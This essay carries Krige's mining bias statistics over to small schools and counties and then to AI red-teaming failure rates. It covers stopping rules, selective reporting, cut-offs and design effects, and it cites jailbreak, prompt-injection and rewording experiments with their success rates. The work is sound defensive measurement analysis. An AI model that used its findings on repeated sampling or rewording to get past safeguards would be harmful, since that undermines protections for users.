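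Mine staff often "cut" very high values, replacing them with lower figures chosen by rule of thumb. They regarded these values as freaks, but Krige considered them a genuine part of a skewed distribution. At one mine with this practice, cutting had lowered the listed grades as a whole without correcting the blocks that needed it. The ratio of later to listed grades averaged 120.6% and showed no clear trend as the listed grade rose. It was 90.5% for blocks listed at 9.0 to 9.9 pennyweights and 126.1% for those listed at 10 or more.

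### Half the samples and a higher cut-off

A mine with a cut-off digs every block whose estimate is above it, so its owners care about the average error across all those blocks. Krige, who calls the cut-off a pay limit, calculated this average for Mine C with 60 samples per block. He repeated the calculation with 30 samples, which he took as the average number for a working face.

| Cut-off | Listed average, 60 samples | True average, 60 samples | Listed average, 30 samples | True average, 30 samples |
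|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.90 | 4.90 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| 2.95 | 5.53 | 5.45 | 5.68 | 5.51 |
| 4.95 | 7.24 | 6.85 | 7.41 | 6.71 |
| 6.95 | 9.18 | 8.37 | 9.41 | 8.00 |
| 8.95 | 11.20 | 9.90 | 11.49 | 9.27 |

At a cut-off of 4.95 pennyweights, halving the number of samples raises the listed average from 7.24 to 7.41 and lowers the true average from 6.85 to 6.71. The gap between them grows from 0.39 to 0.70 pennyweights. The listed average rises because larger errors push some estimates further above the cut-off. The true average falls because those errors also let in more poor blocks and exclude more rich ones.

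The gap between listed and actual grade also widens as the cut-off rises. With 30 samples, the ore's actual grade is 97% of its listed grade at a cut-off of 2.95 but only 81% at 8.95. Blocks that pass a high cut-off have estimates far above the mean, partly by luck.

The tonnage above a cut-off can be almost right even when the grade is wrong. With Krige's parameters, 40.6% of the rock in Mine C is truly richer than 4.95, and 39.9% is listed as richer when each block has 60 samples. At a cut-off of 8.95, the true share is 5.3%, but the listed share is 6.5% with 60 samples per block and 7.5% with 30. The information effect distorts tonnages in the same way as the support effect because it also widens the distribution without moving the mean.

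Mistakes about individual blocks are more common than the totals suggest. At a cut-off of 2.55, 9.55% of the rock in Mine C is actually too poor to mine, but the list would class 12.57% as waste. Of that 12.57%, 8.26 percentage points are poor rock and 4.31 points, about a third, would be worth mining. Poor rock equal to 1.29% of the mine is also listed as ore. Good rock is misclassified more often than poor rock because there is much more rock just above this cut-off than just below it.

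When samplers return to the listed ore and take 30 samples per face, some of it will appear to be waste. Krige's model predicted that this would happen to 8% of the listed ore, but the actual figure in one year was 13%. Krige attributed the difference to Mine C having more rock in its lowest payable classes than a lognormal distribution would give.

Units picked for high estimates can disappoint even when the samples are right on average, but sometimes the samples are also biased. Krige cites experiments by Herbert Sichel in which samplers cut too little of the waste on either side of a narrow gold-bearing band, and so overstated the gold by as much as 24%. With that error, a mine would find only 81% of the listed gold even if it dug everything. If it also selected faces on 30 samples each, at a cut-off equivalent to 4.95, it would find 73% of the gold listed for those faces. Conditional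 bias causes the further drop, which disappears if the mine digs everything because the underestimated blocks then make up for the overestimated ones.

Mines commonly compared the gold they recovered with the amount they had estimated from samples. Krige pointed out that selecting faces to mine on a limited number of samples would make recovery fall short of the estimate, so part of the shortfall came from overestimation rather than lost gold.

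### Small schools and small counties

The same arithmetic causes problems outside mining when people rank groups of different sizes by their averages. *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) collects several cases. The equation is the square-root rule for the spread of an average, which Abraham de Moivre described in 1730.

The US counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural and in the Midwest, South and West. So are the counties with the highest rates, which are often next door, so clean air and fresh food are a poor explanation for the low rates. Both groups of counties have small populations. A county of 100 people has one of the lowest rates in the country if nobody dies of kidney cancer, and one of the highest if one person does. In Wainer's plot, the rates of small counties range from 0 to 20 per 100,000, while those of the largest all lie near 5.

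Schools show the same pattern. In the 1990s, the Gates Foundation and other donors began paying for smaller schools, partly because small schools were unusually common among the best performers. Wainer and Harris Zwerling checked this with fifth-grade scores from 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania. Six of the 50 highest-scoring schools were among the 50 smallest, when chance would give one or two. But nine of the 50 lowest-scoring schools were also among the 50 smallest. Across all the schools, average scores barely changed with school size.

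School size can still have a real effect on scores. In the eleventh grade, small schools were again overrepresented among both the highest- and lowest-scoring schools, but this time scores rose with enrolment. Wainer suggests this is because large high schools can offer more subjects and more specialised teachers.

North Carolina paid bonuses to the schools whose scores improved most over a year. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom the statistician Gelman quoted on his blog in 2005, reported that the smallest tenth of schools won the top honours 27% of the time, and the largest tenth about 1%. The worst results also came from the smallest tenth. A few unusually strong or weak pupils in a new intake can greatly change a small school's average.

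One of Wainer's examples is weaker. He notes that among the 200 largest US cities, none of the ten biggest is on an insurer's list of the ten safest for drivers or its list of the ten least safe. But those lists cover only 20 of the 200 cities, so even if size made no difference, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of the ten biggest appeared on either.

People often look for a cause when extreme results later move back towards the average. Wainer mentions the "sophomore slump", the poor season that tends to follow an athlete's outstanding one, and Horace Secrist's book *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business*, which gave an economic explanation for what was only regression to the mean. The mine managers who wondered where their gold had gone were similarly looking for a cause.

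The schools and counties have the same basic problem as Mine C, because chance adds to the real differences between units and pushes some of them to the ends of the list. Krige modelled blocks with equal numbers of samples, so his result doesn't depend on small units being more common at the extremes. It concerns how far a high estimate falls when new samples come in. Wainer's figures show that small Pennsylvania schools are overrepresented at both ends of the ranking, but he doesn't estimate how much of the variation among them is real or report how the top ones did the following year.

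The true value is also less clear for schools than for ore. A block of ore has a fixed grade, and the samples are a tiny part of it. A school's average may cover every pupil who took the test, which would make it exact for that year. The small schools at the top really did have the highest averages, just as a rich chip of ore really is rich, so this part of the pattern is a support effect. The average becomes an estimate only when someone uses it to judge how well the school teaches or how its next pupils will do, which is what a foundation needs to know when deciding whether to pay for smaller schools.

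## Are failure rates from small red-teaming samples biased in the same way?

A single failure rate is not biased, however small the sample. Bias arises when people leave out some of the rates, stop testing as soon as they find a failure, or count how many rates are above a limit.

### One rate is right on average

An estimate is unbiased if it would average out at the true value over many repetitions of the same test. To prove this for a failure rate, score each trial as 1 or 0 as before, so that the average score is *p*. The number of failures *k* is the sum of *n* scores, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so *k* averages *np*, and

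E[*k*/*n*] = *np*/*n* = *p*.

The proof holds for any *n*. Even a test with one prompt is unbiased, since its failure rate is 100% with probability *p* and 0% otherwise, which averages to *p*. The trials don't have to be independent either, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the outcomes are related.

The proof holds only if the tester fixes *n* in advance and every trial is of the kind that *p* describes. It also defines a failure as any output the judge flags. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the criteria it is meant to apply, and *k*/*n* is an unbiased estimate only of the rate at which the judge flags outputs.

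That rate can be far from the rate of harmful outputs. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Checked against human labels, its automated judge flagged 37.9% of the acceptable responses and missed 16.4% of the violating ones. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all responses, and it flagged only 18.65% of those given under attack. Whatever the judge's real error rates are, running more prompts would not remove the bias they cause.

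Even with a perfect judge, an unbiased estimate of the failure rate can be misleading in almost every individual test. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and the tester runs 250 prompts. The chance of no failures is 0.999²⁵⁰, or 77.9%, so most tests give a rate of zero. One failure gives a rate of 0.4%, so the other 22.1% of tests give at least four times the true rate. No test can give exactly 0.1%, but the average over all tests is still correct, because the tests with failures average 0.45%, and 22.1% of 0.45% is 0.1%.

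Larger samples make this less extreme. According to Kaur, at the same true rate, the chance of finding no failures is 59.4% with 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench) and 12.2% with 2,100.

If a tester recalculates the rate after every trial, it stays at zero until the first failure, jumps, and then drifts down until the next one. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent a single prompt to a model at two settings of the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. They saw no harmful outputs at 0.7 and four at 1.0. The limits they calculated for the failure rate jumped as the failures came in. Seeing no failures at 0.7 doesn't mean the true rate there is zero, and Nazeri and colleagues point out that true rates rarely are.

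### Leaving out the clean results

Suppose a tester runs 50 prompts in each harm category but lists only the categories with at least one failure. The rates on the list are now biased upwards. Clean results contribute nothing to the average of *p*, so the tests with failures have to supply all of it, although they make up only a share 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of the tests. Their average is therefore

E[*k*/*n* | *k* ≥ 1] = *p*/[1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ].

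| True failure rate | Chance of getting on the list | Average rate when listed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 2.05% |
| 0.5% | 22.2% | 2.26% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 2.53% |
| 3% | 78.2% | 3.84% |
| 10% | 99.5% | 10.05% |

With 50 prompts, no listed rate can be lower than 2%, so categories with true rates of 0.1% and 1% look almost the same on the list. The bias nearly disappears at a true rate of 10%, because almost every such category has a failure and gets listed.

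Geneticists have the same problem when they estimate penetrance, the probability that a person who carries a gene variant develops the disease it causes. They usually find a rare variant because somebody is ill, so a family enters the data only if at least one carrier is affected. Paterson, Seok and Vieland (2023), in *The effect of ascertainment on penetrance estimates for rare variants*, simulated families with two siblings and a true penetrance of 50%. Counting the affected carriers gave an average estimate of 86% to 89%, depending on how strongly recruitment favoured families with several affected members. When the true penetrance was 5%, the estimate was still above 70%. Adding more families didn't correct the estimate, because each new family was selected in the same way.

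A common correction is to drop one affected person from each family before counting. Paterson and colleagues found that this gave the right average, 50%, when a family's chance of recruitment was proportional to its number of affected members. Under other recruitment rules, the average ranged from 38% to 60%.

The equivalent for red teaming would be to drop one failed prompt from each listed category and report (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1). If the tester lists every category with at least one failure, the reported rate for a category with a true rate of 1% would average 0.54%, so the correction overshoots. Publishing the results for categories with no failures as well is much easier.

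Readers often can't tell how many trials a published rate is based on. A rate of 2% could be one failure in 50 or 20 in 1,000. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that safety benchmarks typically give a single figure without a confidence interval. In nine public documents about leading AI models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both the exact number of failures and the exact number of trials.

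### Stopping at the first failure

A red teamer looking for a weakness has little reason to continue after finding one. If the first failure comes on trial *N*, they may report a rate of 1/*N*. This has the same form as the usual *k*/*n*, with one failure in *N* trials, but the number of trials now depends on the results.

The first failure comes on trial *N* if the *N* − 1 trials before it are harmless, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻¹. The average reported rate is therefore

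E[1/*N*] = *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)/2 + *p*(1 − *p*)²/3 + …

The series *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/3 + … adds up to −ln(1 − *x*). Setting *x* to 1 − *p* gives

E[1/*N*] = *p* ln(1/*p*)/(1 − *p*).

If the true failure rate is 1%, the average reported rate is 4.65%. Much of the excess comes from the one test in a hundred that fails on its first trial, which gives a reported rate of 100% and adds one percentage point to the average. Only about a tenth of tests end within ten trials, but they contribute 2.86 of the 4.65 points. A more typical test ends around the 69th trial and gives a rate of about 1.4%.

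The bias is another case of Jensen's inequality. The average of *N* is 1/*p*, but 1/*N* is a convex function of *N*, so the average of 1/*N* is higher than *p*. The exaggeration grows as failures get rarer. The average reported rate is about 3 times the true rate when the true rate is 5%, and nearly 7 times when it is 0.1%. Limiting the number of trials barely helps. If the tester gives up after 50 harmless outputs and reports zero, a true rate of 1% is still reported as about 4.1% on average.

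Continuing to a larger number of failures works much better. Mendo (2010), in *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling*, gives a formula that J. B. S. Haldane published in 1945. If testing stops at failure number *r*, on trial *N*, the unbiased estimate is

(*r* − 1)/(*N* − 1).

When testing stops at the tenth failure, the ordinary rate *r*/*N* is only about 11% too high on average if failures are rare, and Haldane's formula removes this bias. According to Mendo, the average squared error of Haldane's estimate is always less than *p*²/(*r* − 2), so with ten failures its typical error is below about 35% of the true rate. But the test takes longer, since reaching ten failures at a true rate of 1% takes 1,000 trials on average. The review *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) covers studies of a nearly identical estimate, (*r* − 1)/*N*, and describes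 the method as reliable in practice for rare events.

When a test stops at the first failure (*r* = 1), Haldane's formula doesn't help, because it gives zero whenever the test lasts longer than one trial. The only unbiased estimate for this kind of test is 100% if the first trial fails and 0% if it doesn't, which ignores the results of all later trials.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and revises them in the light of the results. The reason for stopping doesn't affect the revised probabilities. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) relies on this principle in proposing stopping rules for tests of language models. For example, if the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *N* − 1 harmless outputs followed by a failure is *p*(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻¹ whether or not the tester planned on *N* trials.

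This doesn't make 1/*N* a good estimate, and the revised probabilities are only as accurate as the prior. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, a failure on the first trial gives an estimate of 67%. That is correct on average for a collection of models whose rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, but far too high for a model that fails 1% of the time.

Stopping early can also change which prompts get tested. *Knowing When to Stop* points out that Inspect AI, a widely used program for running such tests, doesn't shuffle the prompts by default. If the file lists the prompts by category, a test that stops early may never reach the later categories.

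### A 1% limit that allows no failures

Suppose a harm category passes if its measured failure rate is at most 1%. With 50 prompts, one failure is a rate of 2%, so the category passes only if there are no failures. A limit of 0.1% or 1.9% would have the same effect. With 1,000 prompts, a 1% limit allows up to ten failures.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing with 50 prompts | Chance of passing with 1,000 prompts |
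|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 77.8% | 98.7% |
| 1% | 60.5% | 58.3% |
| 2% | 36.4% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 21.8% | Under 0.01% |

With 50 prompts, a category whose true failure rate is half the limit fails the test more than a fifth of the time, and one at three times the limit passes more than a fifth of the time. The larger sample almost eliminates both errors, but a category exactly at the limit still has a roughly even chance of passing.

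Small changes in the wording of a cut-off can also greatly change the share of categories that pass. With a true failure rate of 2% and 50 prompts per category, a rule of "less than 2%" allows no failures and passes 36.4% of categories, while "at most 2%" allows one failure and passes 73.6%.

Maple and colleagues adopted the AILuminate grades, including the 0.1% limit for Excellent, but used far fewer prompts, with 24 for each of 11 hazards (264 in all). They first sent each system the unchanged prompts to get a baseline, then turned the prompts into jailbreaks.

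One violation in 264 responses is a rate of 0.38%, which is above the 0.1% limit for Excellent, so a system can get that grade at baseline only if it has no violations. A system whose true rate is exactly 0.1% would have no violations 77% of the time, and one whose true rate is 0.5%, five times the limit, would have none 27% of the time. If the same limit is used for a single hazard with 24 prompts, a system with a true rate of 3% has a 48% chance of being graded Excellent.

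In the published results by hazard, a percentage can represent very few failures. Each baseline rate covers 192 responses, from eight systems given 24 prompts each, so the lowest rate, 1.56% for violent crimes, represents three violations. At least five of the eight systems therefore had no violations for that hazard, and any system with a violation had a rate of at least 4.2%. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the 24-prompt baseline is the smallest sample in their benchmark and the easiest to enlarge.

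### One hundred harm categories

The mining error concerned a whole list of units, so the equivalent here is a list of failure rates. Suppose a model is tested on 100 harm categories, with a true failure rate of 0.5% in 90 of them and 3% in the other ten. The mean of the true rates is 0.75%, and their standard deviation also happens to be 0.75 percentage points.

A tester runs 50 independent prompts in each category. Krige's sum for block estimates applies here too, with *p*(1 − *p*) as the variance of a single trial. In squared percentage points,

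variance of measured rates = 0.5625 + 1.4775 = 2.04.

The first number is the variance of the true rates, and the second is the average of *p*(1 − *p*)/50 over the 100 categories. The standard deviation is therefore 0.75 percentage points for the true rates and 1.43 for the measured rates, while the mean is 0.75% for both. Almost three quarters of the variance in the measured rates comes from chance.

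All of this extra spread comes from the information effect and none from the support effect, because each category has a fixed true rate.

The next table groups the 100 categories by their number of failures. The counts are averages over many repetitions of the test.

| Failures in 50 prompts | Measured rate | Categories | Of these, true rate of 3% | Average true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 72.2 | 2.2 | 0.58% |
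| 1 | 2% | 21.0 | 3.4 | 0.90% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.85% |
| 3 | 6% | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.70% |
| 4 or more | 8% or more | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.96% |

This is conditional bias, as in Krige's Mine C. Categories with a measured rate of 4% have an average true rate below 2%, and categories with no observed failures have a true rate above the measured zero. The measured rate is still somewhat informative, because the average true rate rises with each additional failure. But a category with one failure is much more likely to be good than bad.

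If the tester flags every category above 1%, the flagged categories have an average measured rate of 2.7% and an average true rate of 1.2%. If the developer then makes a change that has no effect and the tester retests the flagged categories with new prompts, their average measured rate will fall by about 55%, and the change will look like a success. Retesting all 100 categories would avoid this, because the measured rates of the unflagged categories would rise enough to cancel the fall.

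Real benchmarks can involve a milder form of the same selection. According to *AILuminate* (2025), which introduced MLCommons' grades, MLCommons takes the two small, openly available systems with the fewest violations and uses the higher of their two violation rates as the reference. Picking systems for their low measured rates tends to make the reference look slightly safer than it is, which makes every other system look slightly worse in comparison. The effect should be small with about 1,000 prompts per hazard, but it would be larger with only 24 prompts per hazard.

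Krige's sum also gives a rough idea of how much of the variation between hazards in the jailbreak benchmark is due to chance. The baseline rates for the 11 hazards range from 1.56% to 20.31%, and their variance is about 36 squared percentage points. If the 192 responses for each hazard were independent, chance would account for about 5 of the 36. So the hazards probably do differ, although the responses are not really independent, because they come from eight systems answering the same 24 prompts.

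Violent crimes had the lowest baseline failure rate of any hazard and the largest increase under attack, at 15.11 points. Sexual content had the highest baseline rate and was the only hazard to improve, with its rate falling by 2.64 points. Maple and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks have the most refusals to overcome where systems refuse most often. They add that hazards with high baseline rates have less room to get worse.

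Regression to the mean would push each hazard in the direction it moved, because luck helped put them both at the ends of the list. But if chance makes up a seventh of the variance, it would move each by only about 1.3 points, which is a small part of the rise for violent crimes but about half of the improvement for sexual content.

### More than one reversal

For 100 categories, the table compares the true number above a cut-off with the average number that a tester would report.

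| Cut-off | Truly above | Reported above, 50 prompts | Reported above, 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 100 | 27.8 | 88.8 |
| 1% | 10 | 27.8 | 11.2 |
| 2% | 10 | 6.8 | 9.7 |
| 3.5% | 0 | 6.8 | 1.5 |

At a cut-off of 1%, the tester using 50 prompts reports an average of 27.8 bad categories, almost three times the actual number. Only 7.8 of these have a true rate of 3%. The other 20 have a true rate of 0.5%, and their measured rates exceed the cut-off by chance. The number reported would also vary between tests, with a standard deviation of about four.

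Lowering the cut-off to 0.2% puts every category's true failure rate above it, but the reported number doesn't change because a category is still counted only if it has at least one failure. The report now misses 72 of the 100 categories. With 1,000 prompts, the counts are much closer to the truth at all four cut-offs.

In Clark's iron and lognormal deposits, the error in the tonnage changed direction once as the cut-off rose. Here the error in the number of categories changes direction three times. The test understates the number above 0.2%, overstates the number above 1%, understates the number above 2% and overstates the number above 3.5%. So no single cut-off separates the counts that a small sample understates from those it overstates.

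This happens because a rate from 50 prompts can only be 0%, 2%, 4% and so on. As the cut-off rises, the reported count drops only at these values. The true count doesn't follow the same steps, so it can cross the reported count several times.

The two true rates in the example also make the pattern more jagged than it might be in practice, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. If the true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 6%, the error with 50 prompts would change direction five times, at about 1.9%, 2%, 3.5%, 4% and 4.7%. If most categories were close to zero and higher rates were progressively less common, it could change only once, as in the mine.

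The average excess over the cut-off is more predictable, because it can't be lower for the measured rates than for the true rates, whatever the cut-off. Each category's measured rates average *p*, so Jensen's inequality applies just as it does to the pieces in a block of ore. With a 1% cut-off, the true average excess over the 100 categories is 0.20 percentage points, and the measured one is 0.47. With a 2% cut-off, too few categories are reported, but the measured average excess is still too high, at 0.19 points instead of 0.10.

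## What is the unit of measurement in a red-teaming sample?

The rate a red-teaming sample gives depends on whether the tester counts harmful responses, prompts, harm categories, models or whole attack campaigns. In a mine, the unit is a block of rock, and the machinery limits how small a block can be, but red teaming has no such limit on its units.

Suppose a test has 100 prompts. Ten of them get a harmful response half the time, and the other 90 never do. The cut-off is a failure rate of 10%.

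| Unit | What the tester reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One response | Share of responses that are harmful | 5% |
| One prompt, sampled many times | Share of prompts with a failure rate above 10% | 10% |
| A category of ten prompts | Share of categories with a failure rate above 10% | 10% if all the bad prompts are in one category, 0% if each category has one |
| The model | Whether its overall failure rate is above 10% | It passes, at 5% |
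| A campaign that tries every prompt once | Share of campaigns that get at least one harmful response | 99.9% |

These are all true rates, so sampling error doesn't cause the differences. Going from prompts to categories is a support effect like the one in Clark's tin vein. If each category has one bad prompt, averaging it with nine good ones gives every category a rate of 5%, and no category is above the cut-off. If the bad prompts are all in one category, the prompts within each category have the same rate, so averaging them removes no variation.

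The campaign is different because one harmful response is enough for it to succeed, however many harmless ones come with it. Its result is therefore not an average of the responses.

### The same request 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much it matters whether the unit is a response or a prompt. They sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, to five open-weight models without any jailbreak. One request asks how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details.

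The study first collected one greedy answer per request, with the model always picking the most likely next word. The study then collected 10,000 answers per request at a temperature of 1.0, with the model picking words at random according to their probabilities. A judge scored each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the study counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
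|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after 1,000 samples per request, it gave harmful answers to more requests.

The two columns differ in how the answers were generated as well as in how many there are. A model that answers a request harmfully 40% of the time at a temperature of 1.0 may never do so in greedy mode, because the most likely words lead to a refusal. The greedy figure is therefore not even a noisy estimate of the failure rate at that temperature.

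In the right-hand column, a request with one harmful answer in 10,000 counts as much as a request with 9,000, so the column doesn't give a failure rate per response either. If every flagged request for Llama-3.1-8B had only one harmful answer, the model's failure rate per response would be 0.0074%.

Judge errors also add up over so many answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless answers. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that this judge does better, since only 17.9% of requests had a flagged answer. If the judge wrongly flagged that model's answers at the same rate for every request, the rate could be no higher than about one in 50,000. But it may make more errors on other models' answers, and Angell and colleagues list among their limitations that such judges can be wrong.

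A single prompt is a narrow unit of measurement, even when sampled many times, because people can ask for the same thing in different words. Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. The rewordings kept roughly the same meaning and did not try to trick the model into answering. The researchers estimated each wording's failure rate with importance sampling, which samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference between that version and the original. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure rate rose from about one in eight million for the original wording to 28% for the worst rewording.

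Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the change, for the same reason that the blocks Krige listed as richest yielded less than estimated. A test with 10,000 direct samples is also too small to confirm a rate of one in eight million. However, direct sampling from the wordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers after fewer tries, so selection can't explain the whole increase.

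### At least one in *k*

If a prompt has a failure rate of *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *k* independent responses is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Failure rate per response | At least one in 10 | At least one in 100 | At least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

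If harmful responses score 1 and harmless ones score 0, a failure rate is the average of the scores, while "at least one in *k*" is the maximum of *k* scores. Increasing *k* leaves the expected average at *p* but raises the expected maximum towards 1. Similarly, adding rock to a block doesn't raise its expected grade, but it raises the expected grade of the richest chip.

The average number of failures is also easy to confuse with the chance of at least one failure. Angell and colleagues imagine a model that gets a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The average is one harmful output a day, and their formula treats that average as the chance of at least one, which would be 100%. The actual chance is 63%, since some days have several harmful outputs and others have none.

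The maximum also depends on how failures are distributed among prompts. Suppose one model always fails on 5% of prompts and never on the rest, while another fails 1% of the time on every prompt. With one response per prompt, their failure rates are 5% and 1%. If a prompt counts as a failure when any of 100 responses fails, the rates are 5% and 63%. The second model looks worse once each prompt has six or more responses. This could be why the ranking of Angell and colleagues' two models reversed.

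The function 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ is concave in *p*. By Jensen's inequality, among sets of prompts with the same average failure rate, the average chance of at least one failure in *k* attempts is therefore highest when every prompt has the same rate.

This explains a result in Chouldechova and colleagues' experiments. They sent 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 models under 49 combinations of settings, and collected 49 responses per prompt for each combination. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate of at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts that had almost never worked did so occasionally, while others worked less often. A shift like this can raise the rate for 49 tries even if the average for a single try stays at 20%. The rate for 49 tries is 20% if 20 of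 the 100 prompts always succeed and the rest never do, but almost 100% if every prompt succeeds a fifth of the time.

Developers now publish rates for several values of *k*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports them for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read. The chance that an attacker succeeds against Fable 5.1 is 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. The corresponding figures for the earlier Claude Opus 5 are 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%.

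The Fable 5.1 figures come from five successes in 7,124 attempts, or 0.07%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success at that rate would be 0.7% in ten attempts and 1.0% in 15, exactly as published. Claude Fable 5's single-attempt rate of 0.6% would become about 8.6% after 15 independent attempts, but the published figure is 6.5%. Some of the test scenarios were probably much easier to break than others.

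The unit that Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 is also a mixture of two models. In 23% of the attempts, a safety filter passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. The attacks succeeded at about the same rate whichever model answered, but that comparison depends on a single success against Opus 4.8.

The slow growth in success rate over repeated attempts is more obvious in figures VentureBeat took from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Without safeguards, a single injection attempt against an agent that operates a computer screen succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of just ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time. So in a large share of the scenarios, nearly every attempt must have failed.

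In a later article, VentureBeat describes a test of Claude Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments, with ten attempts in each. Anthropic published both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of environments in which at least one did. The second share must be between one and ten times the first. The two are equal if the attempts in each environment either all succeed or all fail, and the second is ten times the first if no environment has more than one success.

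Attackers often learn from each failed attempt, and when they do, the formula doesn't apply. Kaur argues that the unit for this kind of testing is the campaign. An expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each based on the last response, has run one trial, not 100. A second trial has to start again with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first.

Suppose one red-teaming campaign sends a model 100 prompts and finds no failures. If half of all such campaigns could break the model, a single campaign would still find none half the time. Someone who counted the 100 prompts as 100 independent trials would wrongly rule out a rate anywhere near 50%.

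### How many prompts are 2,000 responses worth?

Sampling the same prompt repeatedly reveals its failure rate, but it doesn't reveal much about other prompts. The usual way to express this is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. It is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if all the observations were independent. For groups of *m* observations with a correlation of *r* between members of the same group,

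design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

The design effect is the earlier formula for the variance of correlated averages, divided by *s*²/*m*. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average.

For responses grouped by prompt, *r* is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts. Suppose a tenth of all possible prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail. The overall failure rate is 5%, so the variance of a single response is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The variance of the prompts' failure rates is 0.1 × 0.5² − 0.05² = 0.0225. So *r* is 0.0225/0.0475, or about 0.47.

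A tester who draws 100 prompts at random and samples each 20 times has 2,000 responses. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.47, or about 10, so the effective sample size is only about 200. A million responses per prompt would raise it only to about 211. To get the precision of 2,000 independent responses, the tester would need 1,000 prompts sampled 20 times each, or 2,000 prompts sampled once each.

Clustering also makes a test more likely to find no failures. With 20 prompts and 20 responses to each, the tester has a 12% chance of seeing no failure in 400 responses, because all 20 prompts may be of the kind that never produces a failure. With 400 different prompts and one response to each, the chance would be about one in 800 million.

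These figures apply if the tester wants to know about prompts outside the sample. If the 100 prompts are the only ones that matter, the differences between them don't count as error. Only the randomness of the responses does, and the standard deviation of the measured rate is about 0.35 percentage points instead of 1.5. A tester therefore has to decide which prompts the rate describes before calculating how precise it is.

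Measured correlations vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name particular people, had 20 responses to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.90 and reduced the effective sample from 2,400 responses to 407. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions built from each underlying rule. The correlation within a rule was about 0.9, and the design effect was about 40. Accounting for this increased the margin of error on a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, which was too wide to separate the three leading models.

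Neither example concerns safety, but safety prompts often come from templates too. According to Kaur, a correlation of 0.1 within families of 25 related prompts gives a design effect of 3.4. If AdvBench's 520 prompts were grouped and correlated like that, they would provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate) directly from the clusters, without assuming the same correlation for all of them. In its examples, the clustered standard error was up to three times the ordinary one. A threefold increase is equivalent to losing eight ninths of the sample.

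The correlation can also depend on the cut-off. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) scored sentences from 946 documents and estimated the share of scores below a cut-off. Drawing whole documents instead of separate sentences reduced the effective sample size by a factor of 3.1 when 80% of the scores were below the cut-off, but by a factor of only 1.6 when 95% were. A tester who changes the judge threshold therefore can't assume the design effect stays the same.

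Anthropic's test of malicious requests to its coding agent has 61 prompts, and each model answers each prompt ten times. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time and Opus 5 refused 83.6%. The effective sample size is between 61 and 610, so the standard error on Mythos 5.1's refusal rate is between 1.2 and 3.8 percentage points.

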